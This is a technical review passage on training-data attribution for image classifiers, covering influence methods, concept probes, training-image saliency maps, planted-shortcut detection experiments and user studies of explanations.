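An image's covariance with itself is the variance of its loss. Adam and colleagues expected this variance to be high for mislabelled training images. Many weight settings classify an ordinary dog correctly, because it shares features with thousands of others. Fitting a dog labelled "teapot" requires more precise weights, so small perturbations should change its loss more. To first order, the variance is also a damped version of self-influence, which Koh and Liang used to find mislabelled examples in their spam dataset.

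To test this, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 ImageNet training images random wrong labels and trained an Inception-v1 until it converged. The average variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others, and the mislabelled images formed a separate cluster on the map. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen normal one 95.8 per cent of the time (a ROC score of 95.8 out of 100).

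Despite this good score, most flagged images could still be correctly labelled. A cut-off that let through 95 per cent of the correctly labelled images in the full training set would still flag about 64,000 of them, compared with at most 1,000 with altered labels. Random labels are also easier to detect than natural mistakes, such as one breed of terrier labelled as another. The experiment doesn't test whether variance separates wrong labels from rare but valid images, which also get high memorisation scores. Adam and colleagues also don't compare variance with the training loss, which takes a single pass through the data to compute.

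Other attribution methods have had some success with the same task on CIFAR-10. *f-INE* (2025) introduces one that uses statistical tests to account for the randomness of training. With a ResNet-18, it found 10 per cent more of the wrong labels than TRAK and 14 per cent more than influence functions, averaged over three training runs. No published experiment compares it with the variance of the loss on this task.

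### Structure that appears during training

Because the loss kernel doesn't require a minimum, Adam and colleagues could also compute it at earlier checkpoints of Inception-v1. Before training, the map had no structure apart from a few unexplained outliers. By step 710, animals had begun to separate from objects. Dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and many smaller groups were distinct by step 3,290. The map had reached its final form by step 5,298. The network seems to have learned broad categories before narrow ones, although Adam and colleagues judged this from the maps and did not report the lift at each step.

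If a network learns in this order, a training image could help a query at one stage and harm it at another. A photograph of a terrier might first teach the network about dogs in general, then make it harder to recognise poodles. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive such changes from singular learning theory. In their account, the probability distribution over weights sometimes moves from one solution to another. While a share p of the probability is still on the old solution, the covariance between the losses on images i and j includes an extra term

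p(1 − p) × (change in average loss on i) × (change in average loss on j)

where each change is the difference between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers both losses by 1, the term is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative. Influence can therefore peak or change sign while the network is learning a new distinction.

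Lee and colleagues tested whether a training example's influence can change sign during training, using a small linear network that learned the properties of eight animals and plants. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but harmed it later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern. Removing the dog for only 100 epochs at a time had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked. The network's inputs were item numbers, not pictures, and the larger experiments used language models, so they have not shown that influence changes sign in an image classifier. If it does, methods such as TracIn that add up an image's effects over training could give a score near zero to an image that helped a great deal at one stage and harmed a great deal at another.

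Xu and Wu (2025) studied images in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*. They picked 256 training examples at random, left each one out for a single epoch at a time, and measured the change in average test loss. They then grouped the examples by how their influence relative to the others changed over training. The table gives the percentage of examples in each group, averaged over 16 runs, for MNIST and for EMNIST, an extended version that includes handwritten letters.

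| Network | Dataset | Stable | Mainly early | Mainly late | Fluctuating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-convolutional | MNIST | 66.6 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 2.5 |
| Non-convolutional | EMNIST | 78.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 83.8 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Convolutional | EMNIST | 86.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 10.0 |

Most images had a stable influence in every case, though the percentages varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 20 points. Xu and Wu also report that early and late influence are only weakly correlated. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless many of the "stable" images lack a clear trend. Averaging over the whole test set could also hide the changes that Lee and colleagues predict, because an image may begin to harm some queries as it begins to help others.

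The timing also matters for finding corrupted training examples. Xu and Wu's method estimates an example's influence within any chosen part of training, using the same step-by-step calculation as unrolled differentiation. It detected corrupted examples more accurately when applied only to the period when the network was converging than when applied to the whole run. A single epoch was enough for an accuracy above 98 per cent. This fits the finding that networks tend to learn memorised images last, when ordinary images have small gradients and corrupted ones account for more of what the network is still learning.

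## Tracing learned concepts and image regions to training images

The methods described so far trace a network's output or loss on one image to whole training images. A training photograph may show a dog, a person and a garden, and its score doesn't indicate which of them affected the network. A score for one prediction also doesn't show which training images the network learned a general property from, such as stripes. Researchers have addressed both problems by combining attribution with concept vectors, sparse autoencoders or saliency maps.

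### Concept probes in a ResNet-18

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, asked which training images matter most when a network learns a concept. They used a linear probe, the two-class classifier whose boundary defines a concept vector. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. If a(x) is the list of one layer's activations for image x, v is the concept vector and b is a constant, the probe's output is

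s(x) = v · a(x) + b

With activations of (2, 1), a concept vector of (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, s is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the concept is present. This output depends on the weights of every layer up to the chosen one. It therefore has a gradient with respect to those weights, and an attribution method can treat it like a logit.

Konz and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images, and added a probe to each. They applied TRAK to the 20 combinations of lower layers and probe. TRAK requires a label for every image, so they used one of the probes to label each image as showing the concept or not. A training image's score for the concept was its average TRAK score over all the validation images.

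They studied two concepts. "Snakes" combined 17 ImageNet classes. "High-low frequencies" meant a finely detailed area next to a smooth one, a pattern that certain units in Inception-v1 detect. For snakes, the top-ranked images showed snake-like textures when the probe was in an early layer and whole snakes when it was in a later one. For high-low frequencies, the top-ranked images included pomegranate seeds against a flat background.

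To test the rankings, the researchers removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 top-ranked images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The accuracy of the probes did not change for either concept, even with about 8 per cent of the training set removed. Sparse probes, which could use only a few of the layer's activations, gave the same result. Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept depends on many images rather than a few special ones. Engel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about individual logits from their trace-kernel plots, without retraining.

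The conclusion is plausible, but the test could have missed a real effect. The validation set for snakes had 170 images, but the one for high-low frequencies had only 20, so the smallest possible change in its accuracy was five percentage points. The probe's own training set also stayed the same, with nearly 2,200 snake photographs. With that many examples, the probe might separate snakes from other things using features that the network had learned from lizards or ropes. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the layer still separates snakes from other images, but not that the network learned about snakes from the snake images left in its training set.

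The ranking itself may also be wrong. TRAK's formula assumes that the network was trained on the same labels that the formula uses. These networks were trained on labels for 1,000 classes, but the formula used concept labels, so the scores describe training that never took place. If the top-ranked images weren't the ones that mattered, removing them would have had little effect even if the networks had learned the concept from only a few images. Averaging over the validation set also hides images that matter a great deal for only a few queries.

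Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoid the mismatch of labels in their work on language models. They start from the influence function and replace only the query's loss with the activation along the concept vector, which gives

∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training example z keeps its ordinary loss. These scores worked better than ordinary influence functions for filtering training data that gave models an "evil" persona. A much simpler score, v · a(z), took 57 seconds instead of 1,170 for 1,000 examples, but sometimes failed when the training data differed greatly from the test questions. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) traces concepts in image generators to their training images.

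### Sex and age in a network that recognises gorillas

Conservationists use networks to recognise individual animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) examined one such network for western lowland gorillas in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* It began as DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Further training on gorillas taught it to give similar activations to photographs of the same animal and different activations to those of different animals. This training did not use labels for sex or age.

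Linear probes found both concepts anyway. The researchers tested the probes on gorillas left out of both the probe training and the gorilla training. The sex probe scored a randomly chosen photograph of a male above one of a female 91 per cent of the time, and the age probe scored an adult above a younger animal 89 per cent of the time. The sex probe still worked well when trained on only one photograph of each of 46 gorillas.

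A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They added the concept vector for sex at a middle layer, let the later layers run as usual, and checked which other gorilla was now the closest match. For 24 per cent of the queries, the match switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Adding random directions caused fewer than 4 per cent to switch. Age was harder to change, because a large enough shift also pushed the activations outside their normal range.

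To find which training images shaped the probe for sex, Nolting and colleagues applied representer points to the probe instead of a network's last layer. When the probe was a support vector machine, only images on or inside the margin contributed, as in DualView. When it was a logistic regression, every image contributed, so the researchers kept the smallest set that made up 90 per cent of the total contribution.

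Blackbacks, males that have not yet grown the silver hair of full maturity, were four times as common in these sets as in the training data. Even experts can confuse them with adult females, and most had average probe scores between those of silverbacks and adult females. The finding makes biological sense, but the method would favour such animals anyway, because representer points give most weight to images near the boundary, where ambiguous animals fall. The choice of images also depended on how strongly the researchers penalised large weights in the probe, although the strength of the penalty hardly changed the probe's accuracy.

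They then removed all the photographs of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe. The 91 per cent figure changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so no individual was essential. Removing some of the gorillas with the largest contributions even improved the probe, which again shows that a contribution to a sum can differ from the effect of removal.

The gorilla experiment refitted only the probe, however, whereas Konz and colleagues retrained the whole network. Its result shows that the remaining photographs are enough to locate the boundary in existing activations, but not what the network would have learned without a given gorilla. DINOv3 could already separate the sexes about as well before its gorilla training, so the features probably came mostly from its original training images, which this attribution doesn't cover. Koh and Liang's dog-versus-fish experiment also used frozen layers,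 so its attribution didn't cover the images that trained those layers either.

The study also produced heatmaps with DualXDA, which passes each training image's contribution back through the layers to the pixels. The maps mostly highlighted faces and sex-related anatomy. In photographs of females nursing an infant, they often highlighted the infant too. The infant is a useful clue that the adult is female, but a network that relied on it could misjudge females without one. The researchers call this a potential shortcut but did not test it by covering the infants.

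Combining the methods produced nearly the same map of a query whichever training image it was paired with, because the activations for different gorilla photographs point in similar directions. Agreement among these maps is therefore not independent evidence from many training images.

### Saliency maps of training images

Training feature attribution marks the regions of a training image that affect its score for a query. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compute the map in four steps:

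1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the query q with respect to the network's weights.
2. Compute the same gradient for each training image z, and use the cosine between the two gradients as the score S(z, q). If the score is positive, a small training step on z should lower the loss on q. If it is negative, the step should raise it.
3. Choose a training image with a high or low score and differentiate S with respect to that image's pixels. The query and the weights stay fixed.
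4. Add random noise to the training image, repeat the third step for about 50 noisy copies, and average the maps.

Koh and Liang had used the same kind of derivative to design harmful changes to training images, not to explain predictions.

To see what the derivative measures, we can treat the training point B = (1, 1) and the query (4, 1) from the first section's two-weight model as two-pixel images. We use output gradients to keep the arithmetic simple. The cosine between the two images' gradients is 0.86. Its derivative is about 0.26 for B's first pixel and −0.26 for its second, because brightening the first pixel makes B more like the query and brightening the second makes it less so.

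A derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Bacha and George motivate their method with a linear model learning the rule y = x₁ + x₂. All its training points lie on the first axis except (0, c). For a query (0, t), the whole prediction comes from the second coordinate of that one point. If c is 2, t is 3 and the penalty on the weights is 1, the prediction is 2.4.

Yet the four-step method would produce a blank map for this example. The loss gradients at (0, 2) and (0, 3) point in the same direction, so their cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its derivative is zero for both coordinates. Photographs rarely match so perfectly, but the example shows that a dark region of a map may still have contributed to the score.

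The main experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One training photograph contained both a person and a dog. Its map highlighted the person when the query showed a person, and the dog when the query showed a dog. An attribution score alone would not have shown which part of the photograph was relevant to each query, and an ordinary saliency map of the photograph would have been the same for both queries.

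### The masking test

To test whether the highlighted pixels matter, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10 per cent. In each of the 1,000 pairs, they kept only the pixels that the map ranked highest and replaced the rest with the average colour of the dataset. They then took one training step on the masked image and measured the change in loss on the test image. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

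| Pixels kept | Change in loss, top-ranked pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 40% | −0.052 | +0.050 |
| 60% | −0.086 | −0.031 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the top-ranked pixels lowered the loss more than keeping random ones, and the difference was statistically significant for up to 60 per cent of the pixels. But keeping 10 per cent helped more than keeping 60 or 70 per cent, which is odd if the map ranks pixels by usefulness. Masked images don't look like photographs, so part of the effect may come from the masking itself.

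Random pixels are also a weak comparison because they are scattered over the image, while the top-ranked ones probably cluster on the object and preserve some of its shape. An ordinary saliency map of the training image might do as well, and including one would have shown whether the link to the query adds anything. The paper describes the test as masking and retraining, but it is one extra training step on an image the network had not trained on. It therefore measures how training on the pixels would change the existing network, not what the network had learned from them.

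### Finding shortcuts

Bacha and George used the maps to study an image of a sheep that the ResNet-18 had labelled as a dog. The most harmful training images were a photograph of a Dalmatian, which resembled the sheep, and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog.

They then planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the corner of the sheep photographs in a training set of sheep and cows, leaving the test photographs unchanged. The network came to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. In one of these misclassified photographs, Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method, highlighted the sheep and could not reveal the square, which was absent from the photograph. The attribution scores pointed to training photographs of sheep with the square, and the maps highlighted the square itself. With only a ranking of images, someone would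 have had to notice that the squares mattered.

A further experiment used dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 17 networks, putting a coloured patch on a different percentage of the dog images for each one, from 0 to 100 per cent. As the percentage rose, the networks mislabelled more patched ships as dogs, and a larger share of the most highlighted pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the patch. This is better evidence than the masking test because the networks differed in what they had learned. But that share may have risen partly because more of the harmful images contained a patch.

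In both experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. To find an unknown shortcut, someone would have to recognise it in the maps, which are noisy and depend on the amount of smoothing. The maps also share the limits of the cosine score, which ignores curvature and predicts the effect of one more training step rather than of removing a training image. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, but these often returned high-loss outliers. They preferred the cosine score partly because its top-ranked images looked more like the query, a criterion that Park and colleagues warn against.

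### Concepts and regions together

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces predictions to both concepts and regions. Its method, MOSAIC, is for vision-language models, which take images and text together. MOSAIC inserts a sparse autoencoder into the model and trains it so that each feature responds to a compact region of an image and to the words that describe that region. It then uses EK-FAC to estimate a training example's influence on a prediction, and divides this influence among the features by multiplying each feature's activation by the rate at which the influence changes with that activation. It does this separately for each word and image patch, so it might link a prediction about a medicine bottle to the bottle in a training photograph and the word "medicine" in its caption.

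The researchers tested the features by switching them off. In one model that answers questions about photographs, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3 per cent of the answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3 per cent. So ranking features by influence finds ones that the model uses.

This test doesn't show that the training examples are right, because Yao and colleagues did not retrain the model without them. They list retraining as future work, and note that the results can depend on the layer and the number of autoencoder features. Konz and colleagues did retrain without the top-ranked images, but did not test whether the network used the concepts that their probes detected.

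## Tests against saliency maps, concept methods and other explanations

Bacha and George traced a red-square shortcut that Grad-CAM missed, but they had planted the square themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used the same test to check whether saliency maps, concept vectors and training-image rankings help someone who doesn't know that there is a shortcut.

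### Networks with a planted shortcut

The researchers used hand X-rays showing five stages of bone development, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class in a dataset by adding a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

They then trained small six-layer networks and ResNet-50s. To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the altered class. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched. For a normal network, the rate had to stay below 10 per cent for every class and all three artefacts.

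They compared the explanations using three measures:

- **Detection** is how closely a spurious network's explanation of an image with the artefact matches an ideal explanation, which marks only the artefact.
- **Cause for concern** is how similar the explanations from spurious and normal networks are on images without the artefact. If they are very similar, someone who has only clean images gets no warning.
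- **False alarm** is how similar the explanations from spurious and normal networks are on images with the artefact. A high value means that the explanation may suggest a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

### Saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of saliency map and compared them by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, with identical pictures scoring 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results on hand X-rays for the plain gradient and for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes them back through the layers. The other two kinds scored close to the plain gradient.

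| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided, blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps did highlight the tag, and the results for stripes were similar. They mostly missed the blur, even on images that contained it. (An appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on blurred images, which is hard to reconcile with these.)

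A highlighted tag is also weak evidence that the network uses it. A normal network's gradient map had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map for a spurious network, compared with 0.65 for the spurious network's own gradient map. For dogs, the normal network's map was closer to the ideal than the spurious network's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, yet 0.37 is a weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce maps this different. The tables don't include that comparison, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the shortcut or from variation between training runs.

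### Concepts and training images

TCAV, the concept method in the test, detected the spurious networks' reliance on the tag or the stripes when it was given a concept vector for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It did not detect the blur. Someone who hadn't thought of the tag would have tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, and TCAV's scores for those concepts did not differ detectably between spurious and normal networks.

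The ACE method avoids the need to name a concept by cutting images into segments and treating each one as a candidate. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Even naming the right concept may not be enough. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it, so a vector for "water" could measure the colour blue.

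Adebayo and colleagues used influence functions to rank the training images. Influence functions can be inaccurate in deep networks, so the team computed them on a linear model that approximated each network's outputs, with a correlation of 0.87. When the query image contained the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for spurious networks than for normal ones. This held for all three artefacts, including the blur that the other two methods had failed to detect. When the query image was clean, a statistical test showed no difference between the rankings from the two kinds of network.

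The researchers therefore advise using a query that contains the suspected artefact. But when they tested clean queries, they counted only how many top-ranked images came from the query's own class and did not consider what those images looked like. Bacha and George's query, a misclassified sheep, had no red square, yet its top-ranked images still revealed the square. The misclassification also gave a reason to investigate. In a hospital, the equivalent would be an untagged X-ray that the network got wrong.

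Counting how many of the returned training images share the query's class can even make a defective network look better. All the tagged training images belong to one class, so a network that relies on the tag tends to return more images from the query's class.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

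| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for uninformed participants, but the medians can also be read as showing that explanations made them more doubtful, since each kind lowered their rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3. Those who saw saliency maps or concepts also rated it one point below the normal network. Training images did worst, because participants who saw them gave both networks a median rating of 3.

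### Evidence that people can't see

Explanations may contain signs of a shortcut that people don't notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by using a detector network in place of people. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. The detector learned from the explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, then classified the remaining 60 as spurious or normal.

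The hardest images for the detector should be clean ones from classes that never had the artefact. The table gives the range of its accuracy on these images across three artefacts (a square, a stripe and random noise). Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency maps (integrated gradients) | 59–69% | 98–100% |
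| Training images (TracIn) | 71–86% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 58–65% | 56–64% |

Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would find no obvious sign of a shortcut in the maps for three-dimensional shapes, yet the detector was almost always right. So the explanations can contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' participants were able to use. But the experiment doesn't provide a way to find an unknown shortcut. The detector learned from classifiers that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal, using the same artefact as in the test, and assembling such a collection requires already knowing about the artefact.

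Cardozo and colleagues also checked the earlier measures on artificial explanations. Saliency maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detection, while perfect maps scored 1. High structural similarity alone therefore does not show that a map is informative.

Comparing explanations across a whole dataset may work better than inspecting them one by one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpRAy, which clusters saliency maps to find unusual groups. SpRAy revealed that a network was recognising horses by photographers' watermarks, without anyone having to suggest watermarks first. It works only when an artefact appears in similar places from image to image, so it would probably miss a blurred background. Later methods cluster the relevance of internal units rather than saliency maps. With either approach, a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster is a shortcut or a valid feature,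 just as a person has to interpret ModelDiff's groups of images.

### Judging predictions with nearest training images

People can also use explanations for the simpler task of deciding whether a prediction is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. About half saw ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw only photographs of dogs. Each participant judged 30 predictions by a ResNet-34, drawn from equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and photographs with small changes designed to fool the network.

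All participants saw the predicted label, the network's confidence and three random training images of the predicted class. Some also saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the prediction. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, which came from a separate network and did not depend on the ResNet-34. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the query's.

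| Additional help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest training images helped participants most, and their advantage over Grad-CAM was statistically significant. All participants had already seen random examples of the class, so the benefit must have come from seeing similar ones. Grad-CAM helped no more than a map that ignored the classifier, so participants seem to have gained little from what it showed about the network.

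On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with the nearest images than with no extra help. If the network confuses two similar breeds, its nearest examples of the wrong breed look almost identical to the query and seem to confirm the mistake. Much of the harm came from the deliberately altered photographs. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to reflect how often each kind occurs, people who saw the nearest images were 82.9 per cent accurate. A rule that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence was 81.1 per cent accurate without human help.

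Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used nearest images averaged 76.7 per cent and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from very few people.

These results support using similar examples to check labels, but they don't test training-data attribution. The researchers chose examples with similar activations and didn't check whether those examples had affected the prediction. A photograph of a lorikeet can help someone see that the bird in the query isn't a lorikeet, whether or not the network learned anything from that photograph.

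The study also casts doubt on automatic scores for saliency maps. Three common scores measure how well a map overlaps the box a person drew around the object. Their correlation with participants' accuracy was never above 0.22. Yet *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the evaluation of attribution maps as the most mature part of the field. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers still rely mostly on computed scores and that evidence from user studies remains mixed.

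A better test of understanding would ask people to predict the classifier's behaviour. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a design. Participants study a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, over three short sessions and take a test after each. One task uses a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves and may rely on the background. The design controls for the possibility that explanations help only by making people pay more attention.

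### Sanity checks of similarity measures

If a training image is to serve as a similar case, people will expect it to resemble the query in some relevant way. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements:

- **Model randomisation:** replacing the trained network with an untrained one should change the ranking of training images.
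- **Identical class:** the top-ranked training image should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- **Identical subclass:** if a network learns only broad groups, such as a random mix of cats, ships and trucks, the top-ranked image for a cat should still be a cat.

They tested 14 measures on image, text and tabular data. For some of these measures, the table gives the average share of queries that passed the last two tests. On CIFAR-10, a random ranking would pass each test about 10 per cent of the time, according to the formula in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024).

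| Measure | Passed model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Inner product of loss gradients | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function as a cosine | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of all layers' activations | No | 87.1% | 73.8% |
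| Cosine of raw inputs | No | 66.9% | 62.1% |

The influence function did worse than comparing raw inputs, which ignores the network. Hanawa and colleagues traced the problem to a few training images with very large gradients. For example, a training gradient of length 100 that has a cosine of 0.05 with the query's gradient gives an inner product of 5 times the query gradient's length. A training gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 is a much better match, but its inner product is only 0.9 times that length. The same few images therefore ranked highest for many unrelated queries. The cosine removes this advantage by dividing by the gradients' lengths, which supports Bacha and George's choice of it for their maps.

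The gradient cosine uses labels, which makes its near-perfect class score less impressive. In logistic regression, it equals the cosine between two inputs multiplied by the cosine between the model's errors on them. The error is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. If the model gives a cat image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fish, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The inner product of this error with that of another cat, say (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), is 0.24. With a dog's error of (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), it is −0.11. The errors on two images with the same label can never have a negative inner product, so the measure favours the right class regardless of what the images show.

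The subclass test is more demanding because the label doesn't reveal the answer. When Hanawa and colleagues used only the cosine between errors, it passed at about the rate expected by chance.

An estimate of influence can also be correct and still fail the class test. If the dog image that helped Koh and Liang's Inception model recognise a clownfish had ranked first, the test would have counted that result as a failure. Hanawa and colleagues care whether people find an explanation plausible, because an apparently absurd example may make them distrust a correct prediction. Their tests therefore address the similarity question rather than the counterfactual one.

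Tests like these have since become part of standard software. *Quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolkit for evaluating training-data attribution. Its page on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, lists ready-made benchmarks for detecting classes, subclasses, wrong labels and shortcuts.

### Methods that study a network's internal parts

Researchers use feature visualisation, circuits and sparse autoencoders to study what a network computes, but not which training images led it to compute that. Prototype networks use examples as part of their computation. We might want to know whether a classifier that recognises ducks uses the water behind them.

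| Method | Evidence that the network uses water | Access and computation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | The water lights up in photographs of ducks | The weights and one or more gradients per photograph | Replace the water and compare outputs |
| Concept vector | Shifting activations towards "water" raises the "duck" logit | The weights and pictures with and without water | Compare with random directions |
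| Training-image ranking | The top-ranked images show water, whatever animal is in them | The training set and either gradients or many retrained networks | Change those images' backgrounds and retrain |
| Feature visualisation | A unit that raises the "duck" logit produces an image of ripples | The weights and many gradient steps per unit | Switch the unit off |
| Circuit | Positive weights lead from water detectors to "duck" | The weights and a lot of human work | Cut those connections |
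| Sparse autoencoder | A feature that is active on water raises the "duck" logit | The weights, activations for many images and a second network to train | Set the feature to zero |
| Prototype network | The "duck" score includes similarity to a patch of water | A new network with this architecture | Cover the water and compare scores |

Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the water can test this without any of these methods, by pasting ducks onto other backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change. This requires only the network's outputs. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to confirm that their networks relied on spurious cues before they tried any explanation. Explanations are most useful for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of, but they performed worst at this in that experiment.

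Feature visualisation and sparse autoencoders have an advantage over TCAV because nobody has to name a concept in advance. A person browsing the units of Inception-v1 could find a ripple detector without having thought of water. But there may be thousands of units or features to look through, and a picture of a blur detector may be hard to recognise. Maps that arrange features by similarity can make browsing easier, and Adam and colleagues point out that researchers have already made them for the sparse-autoencoder features of image models.

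A circuit provides more detail than a training-image ranking about how the water affects the output. It could show, for example, that water raises the "duck" logit only when the network also detects feathers, but it wouldn't show why the network learned this. A training-image ranking might reveal that nearly all the training ducks were on water, which would suggest adding images of ducks on land as a remedy. Methods such as MOSAIC try to combine these two complementary kinds of evidence.

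A prototype network uses similarity scores to compute its label, so there is no separate explanation that could disagree with it. It is still unclear what the similarity means, because a match with a patch of water might depend on its colour, its texture or the edge of a wing in the corner.

Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Cardozo and colleagues tested any of these four methods. The planted blur would be a good test for them, since saliency maps and TCAV failed to detect it. Researchers could train an Inception-v1 on images with the blur in one class, show its units or autoencoder features to people who don't know about the blur, and count how many find it.

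### A controlled test for image attribution

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on language models in *Under the Influence*. They found that the training examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average but often lacked the property in question. An equivalent test for images would need a property, such as a water background, that researchers can identify in every training image and remove. Composite datasets like Waterbirds are suitable because their makers chose each bird's background.

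The researchers would train some networks on the full dataset and others on a version without water. Deleting every photograph with water would also remove most of the waterbirds, so pasting the same birds onto neutral backgrounds would be better. They would then pick queries that only the networks trained on water classify correctly. The water images are known to matter as a group for these queries, so the researchers would score an attribution method by the share of its top-ranked images that show water.

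Each query could be a pair of images showing the same bird on water and on land. Subtracting one image's influence scores from the other's would help separate the effect of the background from that of the bird. Because training is noisy, the test would also need several training runs for each version of the dataset. It would also need a comparison with a simple search by activations, which might find the water images just as well.

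Konz and colleagues started from TRAK's ranking and removed the images it placed highest for a concept, so they couldn't tell whether the ranking was wrong or the model had learned the concept from many images. Removing images with a known property first would distinguish the two, because researchers would show that those images mattered before judging any ranking.
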